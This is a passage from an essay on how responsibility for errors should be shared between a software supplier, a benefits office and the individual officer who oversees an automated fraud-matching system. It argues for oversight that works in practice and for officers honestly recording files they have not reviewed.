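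Even so, the result should worry anyone who designs an overseer's screen, because a supplier could make an officer feel responsible by giving her two buttons, even if neither would let her save the claimant's rent money. Faas and colleagues warn against this use of what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, and argue that it would be unreasonable to hold a person responsible when an aid has made oversight ineffective. If the benefits office's software disabled "cancel" on every file above a certain score, the people who chose that score would be responsible for those suspensions, even if the officer felt guilty.

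Faas and colleagues also found that participants held the AI and its developer about equally responsible. Most philosophers deny that today's machines can be responsible for anything. An officer who believes they can be may assume that the software has already considered whether a suspension is fair, and therefore not consider the question herself.

### What others owe the officer first

The supplier can shift responsibility to the officer only for what it has put within her control. If it instructs her in the manual to verify every match, it must show the records she needs on her screen. The supplier must also tell her about known weaknesses, such as matching by name alone, and warn her when an update changes them. If it hides a fault she could not have discovered, it should answer for the resulting suspensions, even if they are all recorded under her name.

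The office, as the deployer, sets her workload and holds most of the evidence about it, so before disciplining her for missing an error, it should have to show that she could have caught it. It could do this by planting a similar file in the normal work of ten other officers. If eight of them catch the error, she probably could have caught it too. If only three do, the working conditions are more likely to be at fault. This test is not conclusive, because all ten might have fallen into the habit of skipping the payroll records. But the managers would then have to explain why they had allowed that habit to spread.

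Public authorities owe the officer rules that cover the human and the machine together. Certifying the software alone repeats the mistake Elish found with autopilots. After a serious failure, investigators should examine the quota, the screen and the software's known faults before deciding how much blame she deserves. The Straits Times column points out that blaming the last human in the process may be unfair and may not lead to structural remedies. If the office dismisses the officer and keeps the quota, her successor will probably miss the same errors.

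### What remains hers

None of this excuses an officer who has what she needs and doesn't use it. She is responsible for checking the records she can open, for the reasons she writes down, and for reporting any fault she sees. She is also responsible for prejudice she had reason to notice, for instance after the office showed her how differently she treats two groups of claimants.

She also has a duty before she opens a file. Modern airliners have systems that steer them away from collisions, and a pilot can sometimes override these systems. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the pilot should check beforehand, or have others check for him, that the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but didn't, and then can't avoid a collision, his responsibility may trace back to that failure. He can't inspect every part of the aircraft, so its designers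 must not make the check unduly difficult.

For the benefits officer, this means saying when the job cannot be done. Suppose a lower cut-off raises the number of files flagged each week from 80 to 150, and she knows from experience that a proper review takes half an hour. She should tell her manager in writing that she can review 80 files, and ask what will happen to the other 70. If he tells her to confirm them unread, he bears most of the blame for any errors in them. If she says nothing and clicks through all 150, she shares the blame, because her manager and the claimants will believe that somebody has read the files.

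The duty has limits. A new officer may not know how long a good review takes, and a tired one may not realise how much she is missing. An officer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs for complaining is partly excused for keeping quiet, and an office that punishes warnings can hardly blame her for not giving one.

If the office ignores her warning, she may have to consider openly refusing the work. Either way, she should never record that she has reviewed a file when she hasn't. If the screen offers only "confirm" and "cancel", she can ask for a third button marked "not reviewed". Until the office adds one, she can write "not reviewed" in the file, where the claimant and any appeals officer will see it.
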